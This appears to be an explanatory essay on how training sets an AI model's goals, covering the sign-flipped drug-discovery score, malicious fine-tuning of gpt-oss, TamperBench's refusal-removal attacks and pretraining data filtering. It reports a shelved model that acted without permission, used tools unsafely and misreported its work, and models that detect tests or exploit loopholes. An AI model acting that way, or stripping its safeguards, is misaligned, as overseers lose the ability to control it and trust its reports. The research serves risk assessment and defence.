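# Controlling a dog-level intelligence that can be trained for good or harm

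## What it means that the trainer sets the goal

Developers train a modern artificial intelligence (AI) system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run a large program on examples, or grade its attempts at a task, and adjust it after each round until its outputs suit them. The finished system has a capability, which is what it can do if directed, and a goal, which is what its training or instructions make it pursue. "Goal" here describes behaviour, without implying inner wishes. The same capability can serve beneficial and harmful ends, a property usually called dual use. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief break in.

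A trainer can teach a dog to lead a blind person across a road or to attack on command, and both jobs use much the same senses, strength and readiness to learn. The trainer chooses which job the dog does. A stranger can judge whether the dog is safe partly from its size, but better from who trained it and for what. Many AI systems depend on their trainers in a similar way, so a large part of controlling them is controlling who may train them, on what material, and with what checks afterwards.

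### LeCun's claim

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the remarks below, is a well-known advocate of the comparison with animals. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) put human-level AI "years to decades" away and expected cat-level and dog-level systems to come first. Two months earlier, he had told TIME that he did not fear human-level AI because AI systems, however smart, would be subservient to people, since "We set their goals".

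LeCun rejects the assumption, made by people who expect an AI takeover, that an intelligent system will want control. Many very clever humans, he argues, have no wish to be anyone's boss. In his account, humans evolved a drive to dominate because they are a social species with hierarchies, and orangutans, which are not social in that way, lack it. An AI system would have the drive only if its builders put it in, which he thinks would be stupid and also bad business, since nobody would buy the result.

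TIME's interviewer then asked what happens if someone with the urge to dominate programs that goal into an AI. LeCun replied that "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, better-behaved systems would take down the bad ones. This answer is part of his wider case for releasing models openly. So even if he is right about intelligence and domination, his argument covers only machines that acquire bad goals on their own. The "we" in his sentence includes anyone able to do the training. In his own lecture, he predicted that a great many people would do it, with linguistic, cultural and interest groups each fine-tuning shared models to suit themselves.

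LeCun was also speaking of a kind of system he hoped to build, in which a program predicts the results of possible action sequences and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. One cost term measures distance from the task's objective. Others, the "guardrail" terms, which he describes as immutable, assign a high cost to unsafe outcomes at every step of the plan. He wanted systems that are controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning", and *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, transcribes him making the same demand in 2025. Such guardrails would constrain the system's planning, but it is harder to see how they would constrain a person who can open the program and change them.

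LeCun said in his lecture that the language models people actually use "are not controllable", and he supported this with a short calculation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays correct about 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that nothing written later can repair an earlier mistake. Those assumptions hold less well for newer models, whose long outputs no longer fail at the rate the formula predicts. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes a model released on 17 November 2026 for demanding professional work, which by OpenAI's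 account beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a benchmark of multi-step professional workflows.

The models of 2026 are not at the level of a dog in any ordinary sense either. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the model would be well above the level of a dog even if they were greatly exaggerated.

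LeCun's ladder measures how well a system understands the physical world. He told TIME that a large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That is more than 10¹⁵ bytes, or about 50 times as much. The interviewer objected that the text holds the recorded knowledge of humanity, while the child's eyes take in basic facts about space and objects. LeCun answered that most human knowledge is never written down. They can both be right, but their points concern how clever the systems are and in what respects. A very clever system can still depend on its trainer for its goal, as a dog does.

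### How training puts a goal into a model

A model of this kind consists mostly of weights: the numbers, often billions of them, that training has produced and that determine what output follows from a given input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Training begins with weights that produce nonsense and changes them in small steps, each of which follows the same rule:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on the chosen data

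The loss measures how far the model's outputs on those data fall short of what the trainer asked for. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size sets how far it moves.

Suppose a toy model has one weight, *w*, and either fetches or guards at a whistle. Its probability of fetching is *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), so *w* = 0 means an even chance. For the standard loss, the gradient is *p* − 1 on an example labelled "fetch" and *p* on an example labelled "guard". Starting from *w* = 0 with a step size of 1, one "fetch" example moves *w* to 0.5 and raises the chance of fetching to 62%, while one "guard" example would instead move *w* to −0.5 and lower that chance to 38%. The update rule is the same in both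 cases, and the only difference is the label, which the trainer supplied.

The rule contains no term for good or bad, so it stays the same if we replace the labels with any other pair of behaviours, one helpful and one harmful. A trainer can add a penalty for harmful outputs to the loss, and careful trainers do something similar, but the trainer chooses that penalty too, and the next trainer can leave it out.

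The toy model also shows how training can be reversed. If the model that has just learned to fetch is given one "guard" example, the gradient is 0.62, *w* falls from 0.5 to −0.12, and the chance of fetching drops to 47%, below where it began. The opposing example changes *w* more than the original one did because the gradient grows with the gap between the model's behaviour and the behaviour in the example. This shows only that the training rule itself does nothing to protect earlier learning. A real model has billions of weights and a long history of training, and how much further training its good behaviour withstands would have to be tested by experiment.

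Trainers apply the rule in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and the loss is high whenever it gave the true token a low probability. The model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage, because knowing some chemistry, for example, helps it predict the next line of a chemistry textbook. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the trainer continues with a smaller set of data chosen to change the model's behaviour or skills, such as examples of good answers to customers. Reinforcement learning is another common method at this later stage. The model produces attempts, a person or a program grades them, and the update makes high-graded attempts more likely.

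Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge of chemistry that the model gained in pretraining stays in its weights, much as a dog trained not to bite keeps its teeth.

Current products show the separation. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it trained the model to decline a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company flags as potentially high risk. One set of weights can therefore give two people different answers to the same question. Anthropic, another American developer, sells two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic restricts Mythos to organisations that it has vetted and to some enterprise customers. A safeguard here means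 any measure that stops a model from helping with harm, whether it is built into the weights or added around the model.

A model's refusal of a dangerous request in a test is therefore poor evidence that it can't do what was asked, because the refusal reflects the goal that the last trainer set.

### A drug-discovery score with one sign changed

The clearest demonstration that someone can reverse a system's goal and keep its capability comes from pharmaceutical research. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how AI for drug discovery could go wrong. The company's researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health. They later admitted that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us", according to King's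 College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They tried misusing the technology themselves so that they would have something to present.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, reported what happened. The company owned a program that proposes new molecules as possible medicines. Other models predict the properties of each candidate, and a score built from those predictions steers the search. Stripped to its two terms, the normal score is

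score = predicted activity − predicted toxicity

where activity means the desired effect on a target in the body. For the experiment the researchers turned the minus into a plus:

score = predicted activity + predicted toxicity

Suppose two candidates both have a predicted activity of 0.8, but one has a predicted toxicity of 0.1 and the other 0.9. The normal score subtracts toxicity from activity, so they get 0.7 and −0.1, and the search moves toward the less toxic one. Changing the sign adds toxicity instead, so they get 0.9 and 1.7, and the program searches just as well as before but moves toward the more toxic one.

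The modified program proposed about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours of machine time. They included an extremely toxic known nerve agent, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted to be worse. Fabio Urbina, the paper's lead author, told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the exercise felt "a little surreal" because it "wasn't any different" from the company's ordinary search for drugs.

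The score defines what counts as better, as the loss does in the update rule. The experiment also shows, as the rule alone does not, that knowledge gathered for safety can serve a harmful goal. The researchers did not have to teach the system about poisons, because they had already built a good model of toxicity to keep patients safe. The better such a model is at recognising what to avoid, the more useful it is to someone who wants to find it. If the company had deleted the dangerous knowledge, it would have lost its safety check. Anyone who proposes to make a system harmless by removing what it knows about harm faces the same difficulty, at least in fields where the protective and hostile uses need the same knowledge.

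The result is less alarming than the number 40,000 suggests. The toxicities were predictions, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Known weapons reappeared in the list, which is some evidence that the score tracked real toxicity, but it is much weaker evidence about the novel candidates, whose predicted toxicity may be wrong. Even after a toxic molecule is identified, making it takes further skill and materials. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged these limits when they wrote of "virtual potential toxic molecules", though they also worried that commercial synthesis firms faced few checks. *A different shade of grey*, a critical reply by von Csefalvay (2022), called the spectre of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons.

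That last remark is a fair argument about marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A list of new poisons may add little for someone who could not make the old ones. But the remark does not affect the finding about control. Ordinary users of a working commercial system reversed its purpose in an evening by changing one sign.

### Where a model differs from a dog

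A dog trainer who wants ten attack dogs has to train all ten, but a harmful model only has to be trained once. The model is a file, so every copy has the full skill of the first and costs almost nothing beyond the storage and the computers to run it. This makes recall close to hopeless if the weights have spread. It also makes dangerous-dog law harder to use as a precedent, since that law can start from one animal and one keeper.

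How much copying matters depends on who holds the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the servers of the developer or a partner, so the developer can still change it or switch it off. TecAdmin's list of the main releases of November 2026, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, contains only closed models. The keeper of each is an identifiable company, at least until someone steals the weights.

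A model can also be retrained much faster than a dog. Training a dog for police or guide work takes months, and so does retraining it, if that works at all. A modest round of fine-tuning can take hours, and the molecule search took less than six hours. A review of a model's behaviour therefore covers only the version the reviewer saw. It is reasonable to assume that last month's assessment of a dog still holds, but assuming the same of a model in someone else's hands requires evidence, such as a record of every training run since.

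A language model can also supply knowledge that its trainer lacks. A badly trained dog can bite, but it gives its trainer nothing that another large dog couldn't. Someone who fine-tunes a language model for a harmful purpose starts with the expertise it gained in pretraining, in law or virology or programming, and may personally have none of it. In early 2024 LeCun told TIME that this hardly mattered because the systems of the time merely repeated public material. He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which had found no added help for would-be makers of biological weapons. He also said that future systems were "a different story". A model with the mathematical results that OpenAI now reports is quite different from the ones he was describing, so his reassurance has to be tested again for each generation.

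In *Position Paper*, an argument about what to expect from advanced AI, Minai (2025) points out that animals have internal drives such as hunger, thirst and curiosity, whereas language models are passive. A dog trainer works with those drives and sometimes against them. In this respect, LeCun's sentence fits a language model better than it fits any animal, because a model has no appetites for its trainer to start from.

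Minai does not expect that to last. He argues that an agent useful in open-ended work, such as a robot nursing attendant, must act without constant guidance and work out its own sub-goals when the unexpected happens. The traits that make this possible also make disobedience and deception possible. He therefore argues that developers should aim for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and should expect no more of an advanced AI than of "well-behaved humans and trained animals". His paper offers reasoning but no experiment, and its step from sub-goals to self-preservation as a necessary drive is open to doubt, since a navigation program chooses its own route without wanting anything. The weaker claim, that a more independent system has more opportunity to act in ways nobody intended, has better support.

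### When the trainer misses

Animal trainers sometimes teach things they didn't mean to teach. In Scientific American's *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, a former trainer who went on to study how people use AI describes an oven buzzer that goes off every time an owner tells a dog to sit. The dog learns to associate sitting with the buzzer as well as the word, and the owner may not notice until they next use the oven. Trainers call this accidental reinforcement. The same mistake can happen when training a model, because the update rule lowers the loss on the data as they are, including any patterns the trainer overlooked. For example, a grader who rewards reports of finished work without checking the work rewards false reports as well as true ones.

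So "the trainer sets the goal" has to mean that training sets the goal, and that the trainer has more influence over training than anyone else. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its research vice-president Amelia Glaese told reporters that the company had taken particular care "to teach Astra to stay in bounds of what the user intended" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The model's system card, a safety document from OpenAI, attributes the improvements in alignment to every stage of training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

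Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Internal tests had found two kinds of failure, according to the Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. First, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Second, it showed more deception than its predecessor, meaning that it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or had not done.

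NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain speaks of "a trade-off" in anything that concerns safety and alignment. Learning to persist at an obstacle helps a model with a hard bug but does harm when the obstacle is a missing permission. It is a guess that the gain in persistence caused the loss of restraint, but this is the kind of result one would expect from Minai's argument.

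The evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the company had good commercial reasons to ship the model, so its admission is easier to believe than a favourable result would be. Another form of control also worked, because testing caught the faults before customers got the model. LeCun proposed in his lecture to solve alignment by trial and error in systems closed off from the outside world. OpenAI held the weights, chose the data and did the grading, but still could not count on getting the goal it wanted at the first attempt. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later.

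A malicious trainer faces the same imprecision, but it is much less of a problem for them. A company whose agent stays within its authority on 99% of tasks still has ten breaches in every thousand tasks, any of which may be serious. Someone who retrains a copy to write fraudulent letters can use a model that succeeds six times in ten and discard the rest.

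## Testing what a model can be trained to do

Watching a dog with its present owner shows how that owner trained it. To learn whether someone else could make it dangerous, an examiner would have to let a skilled trainer try in a safe place. AI developers can do the same with a model by training a private copy towards harm and measuring what it can then do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

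A full test goes through these steps:

1. Name the harm. "Dangerous in biology" is too vague to measure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, is more specific. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.
2. Find out what people can already do with the internet and existing models.
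3. Have a well-resourced team fine-tune the model towards the harm. The team should be at least as able as the attackers the developer is worried about, because a clumsy attempt can produce a low score from a dangerous model.
4. Compare the result with what people could already do, and with a threshold fixed before anyone saw the scores. A developer that sets the threshold afterwards can always find one that its model stays under.
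5. Ask outsiders to review the method early enough for the team to change it.

The two comparisons in step 4 can lead to different conclusions. Let *m* be the fine-tuned model's score, *b* the best score that people can already get from existing tools, and *T* the threshold. Marginal risk is roughly *m* − *b*, and *T* − *m* is how far the model is below the level the developer considers dangerous in itself. With *T* = 60, *b* = 45 and *m* = 48, the model adds 3 points and is 12 below the threshold. A second model, with *b* = 61 and *m* = 62, adds only 1 point but is 2 above the threshold. A developer who looked only at marginal risk would judge the second model safer to release.

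### Why the shipped version is the wrong one to test

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models often did much less than this. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers had estimated the possible harms of recent releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. That rate describes only the version the developer released. In 2023, researchers had already used a small amount of inexpensive further training to remove the refusals of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

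Testing only the released version of a model can greatly underestimate what it can be trained to do. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, the same model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

An open-weight model loses other safeguards as well as its refusals. Developers of closed models put filters around them, watch for misuse and enforce rules on their customers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone holding the weights can trivially switch such filters off, and that the developer generally can't monitor what they do. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outsiders found that it flattered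 users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Tests often give unclear answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model has to settle such doubts before release, or accept them for as long as copies exist.

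### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. The team first removed the model's refusals, and it then declined almost no unsafe requests while keeping its general ability. They then tried to raise its skill in biology and cybersecurity.

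For biology, they gave the model extra practice in web browsing and answering specialist questions. They compared the result with human experts, other open-weight models, and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The table combines the findings of Wallace and colleagues with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
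|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | about 20% | above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (the experts' most common answers) | between the two |
| Finding faults in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | below the median |
| Finding faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below the 80th percentile |

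Tacit knowledge here means what people in a field know from practice or from each other and rarely write down. For the last test, PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that do not appear online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Twelve other experts took the test to provide the human score. Across the four tests, the model was strong on knowledge it could put into words and weak at working out why an experiment had failed.

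The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other tests. (In the model card, which covers the final release version, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too.) It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often not by much. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as good on tacit knowledge, and on the long questions the differences between models were no larger than the noise. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, another Chinese open-weight model.

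Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models towards harm, so those models' scores probably underestimate what an attacker could get from them, and the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss added. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, overestimating what it adds is safer than underestimating it.

The extra training improved the model's cybersecurity skills very little. The team trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, its improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. On five simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole operation, every model scored 0% without help.

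Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals made no difference there, whereas in biology it accounted for much of the gain. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily to work through long tasks, and a little more training on puzzles didn't fix these weaknesses.

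They also examined how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 5%, twelve attempts would succeed 46% of the time. But a model that fails a puzzle tends to fail it again for the same reason, so the team replaced *k* with *k* raised to a power α that reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. If α were 0.5, twelve attempts would count as only about three and a half independent ones, and the chance would fall to 16%. After fitting the formula to their data, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures wouldn't stop an attacker who is privately searching published code for weaknesses, but they would probably expose one trying to stay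 unnoticed on someone else's live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the state of the art in biology among open-weight models, because on most tests an existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August 2025.

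### How well the decision held up to review

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss is below High because o3 is below High and fine-tuned gpt-oss is on the whole no better than o3. The scores give good support for the comparison with o3, but o3's own rating depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for High, which outsiders can't check.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside reviewers. METR (2025) reports that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was the test on published laboratory procedures, so that result mattered a great deal. METR asked for extra checks on it, and an earlier version of the test was found to overestimate performance. OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. At METR's request, OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on material closer to the test. The model still scored below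 the experts, which is better evidence than the first draft of the study could have offered.

METR had less success when it asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert scores the model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that the judgement is "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI may well have fixed them in advance, as a good test requires, but readers can't verify this. There was also little room for error, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. The safety document for ChatGPT agent, a closed product, had come out less than three weeks before gpt-oss.

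The review had other limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it made one material edit at OpenAI's request and did not change its conclusions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that its team could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review still changed the study. METR, SecureBio and a third reviewer, Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

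### Testing many models for willingness

Few groups could repeat OpenAI's study, which needed expert material and a great deal of computing. A narrower test checks only whether someone can make a model comply with harmful requests without ruining it. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 21 open-weight models. Most were ordinary versions from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, but five were copies of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

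The team altered each model in nine ways. Six involved further training on various kinds of harmful material. One interfered with the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights. The other two used only harmless training material, to imitate a customer who accidentally damages a model's safeguards while adapting it for ordinary work.

An automatic grader scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The team measured general ability with 560 questions from a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model and method they tried about 40 variations and kept the one that solved this problem:

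maximise harmfulness, subject to ability after tampering ≥ 0.9 × ability before

The condition matters because tampering can make a model much less capable. When the team dropped the condition, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. The model scored high on harmfulness, but it may not be much use to a criminal.

Even with the condition in place, the worst harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. These are small models, but a shorter trial on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar or higher scores. Harmless training also made models more willing to do harm, though to a lesser extent.

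None of the defences withstood the attacks at full strength. Among the five hardened copies, the best result came from a method called TAR, which lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But it had also cut the model's general score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone tampered with it. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences themselves, to three models each, and found none that both resisted the full set of attacks and left the model useful. Some did help against a deliberately weakened attack. A defence called Booster did best, cutting one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after careful tuning. Such a defence might stop a careless customer, but it did not stop the same attack at full strength. The study covered only defences that make a model refuse, not those that keep dangerous knowledge out of it.

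A high score on this test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because a small model can answer a harmful question specifically and without refusing but still get the answer wrong. The results do support a working rule that anyone assessing an open-weight model should assume someone will get it to comply with harmful requests, and should focus on finding out what it can do then.

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would adopt their method. Anyone judging a later open-weight release should check its documents for scores from a version that the developer itself trained towards harm, along with the budget it assumed for the attacker, the threshold and the reviewers' names. Even a good refusal rate is no substitute for these scores. Outside researchers can test willingness on any model with public weights, as Hossain and colleagues did, but they seldom have the money or specialist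 material to find the most harm the model could do.

### When the attempt was too weak

A low score can mean that the model lacks a capability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and there is no way to prove that it was thorough. Wallace and colleagues list several things a determined attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by splitting a task among several cooperating copies. They also did not restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

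This problem gets worse over time for open-weight models, because the study measured what one strong team could do in the summer of 2025, and people will still be able to train gpt-oss with the methods of 2030. METR points out that the study also didn't cover the possibility that a biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker could retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which others could then build on.

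The model can also make the test less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. The loopholes inflate scores, and OpenAI's team had to block websites that contained the answers. A model that recognises a test could also score too low by doing less than it can, and a dangerous capability might go undetected.

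### When the questions stand in for the work

Most of OpenAI's biology scores come from written questions, but the harm it had named was a novice making a biological threat, which takes weeks of hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models help novices with laboratory work rather than written questions. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers off.

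The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no procedures, and the participants had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

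In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 (6.6%). Models of that generation were beating experts on several of the written tests, so if those tests had been a good guide to practical help, the AI group should have been well ahead. Two findings help explain why it wasn't ahead. In one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so participants ordered sooner but not more accurately. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

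The models may still have helped. With only nine successes in total, the result is compatible with the AI group's success rate being anything from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, their best estimate was that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

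The trial most plausibly shows a modest benefit that mostly disappeared before the end of the work. This result applies to novices using general-purpose models from mid-2025. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, and the trial did not test how much they would help the same people. A trained biologist, who already has the practical skills the students lacked, might also gain more from the same advice.

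So written tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. Wallace and colleagues say much the same about their cybersecurity puzzles. A poor score is strong evidence that a model lacks skills an autonomous attacker would need, provided the elicitation was good, but a good score does not prove that the model has reached High. A high score should be followed by a practical trial like Hong's, but such trials are slow. Hong's laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, by which time developers had newer models on the market.

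### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk depends on what other developers have already released, which changes quickly. When OpenAI began its biology comparison, its main open-weight rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's comparison. SecureBio had finished its tests by the time OpenAI added them, but OpenAI's follow-up found both competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. Their release strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, even though its capability hadn't changed.

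The next developer can use the same reasoning, now with gpt-oss as part of the baseline. Suppose that the dangerous level is a score of 60, the best open-weight model scores 40, and every developer follows a rule of adding no more than 4 points. After five releases, the best model could score 60 without any developer having broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. In the notation used earlier, *b* rises with each release and only *T* can limit the increase, which is a good reason for developers to publish *T*, as METR asked OpenAI to do.

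## Keeping harmful abilities out of the model

A test finds a dangerous capability only after the developer has paid to train a model that has it, so developers also try to stop models from acquiring such capabilities or make it hard for anyone else to bring them out. They can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, remove the knowledge from a finished model (usually called unlearning), or train the model to resist later tampering. In each case they want tamper resistance, which is how much further training a safeguard withstands before it fails.

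### Declining and not knowing

Two models can give the same unhelpful reply to a question about growing a virus, one because its developer trained it to refuse and the other because its training data didn't cover the subject. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI about a paper of the same name, describes refusal training and input filters as ways of suppressing knowledge the model still has.

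Suppose a model stores 1,000 dangerous facts, and a single setting controls whether it outputs them. Refusal training turns the setting off. If someone then retrains the model on 20 of the facts, the setting turns back on and the model outputs the other 980 too, although none of them appeared in the new data. If the model had never learned the facts, the same retraining would teach it only those 20 and perhaps a few that follow from them, and the attacker would have to find and supply the rest. Real models don't store facts this neatly, but the example shows why teaching a model dangerous facts it never learned should be harder than undoing its refusal training.

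### Filtering the pretraining data

The main test of this idea comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the blog post. They worked at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team pretrained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For the others, the team first filtered out text on dual-use biology, in these steps:

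1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched every pretraining document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, more than 91% of the total, went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, which had learned from 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team discarded those that scored above a threshold.

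The word search might flag a health notice telling people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but the classifier would let it through. Searching for words takes very little computing, and the classifier had to check fewer than a tenth of the documents, so the whole process used about 0.83% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. That removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a final part that used more specialised text.

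The team measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of harmless biology related to biological threats. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version, in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, about what guessing would give. On the multiple-choice version the scores were 43.0% and 35.4%.

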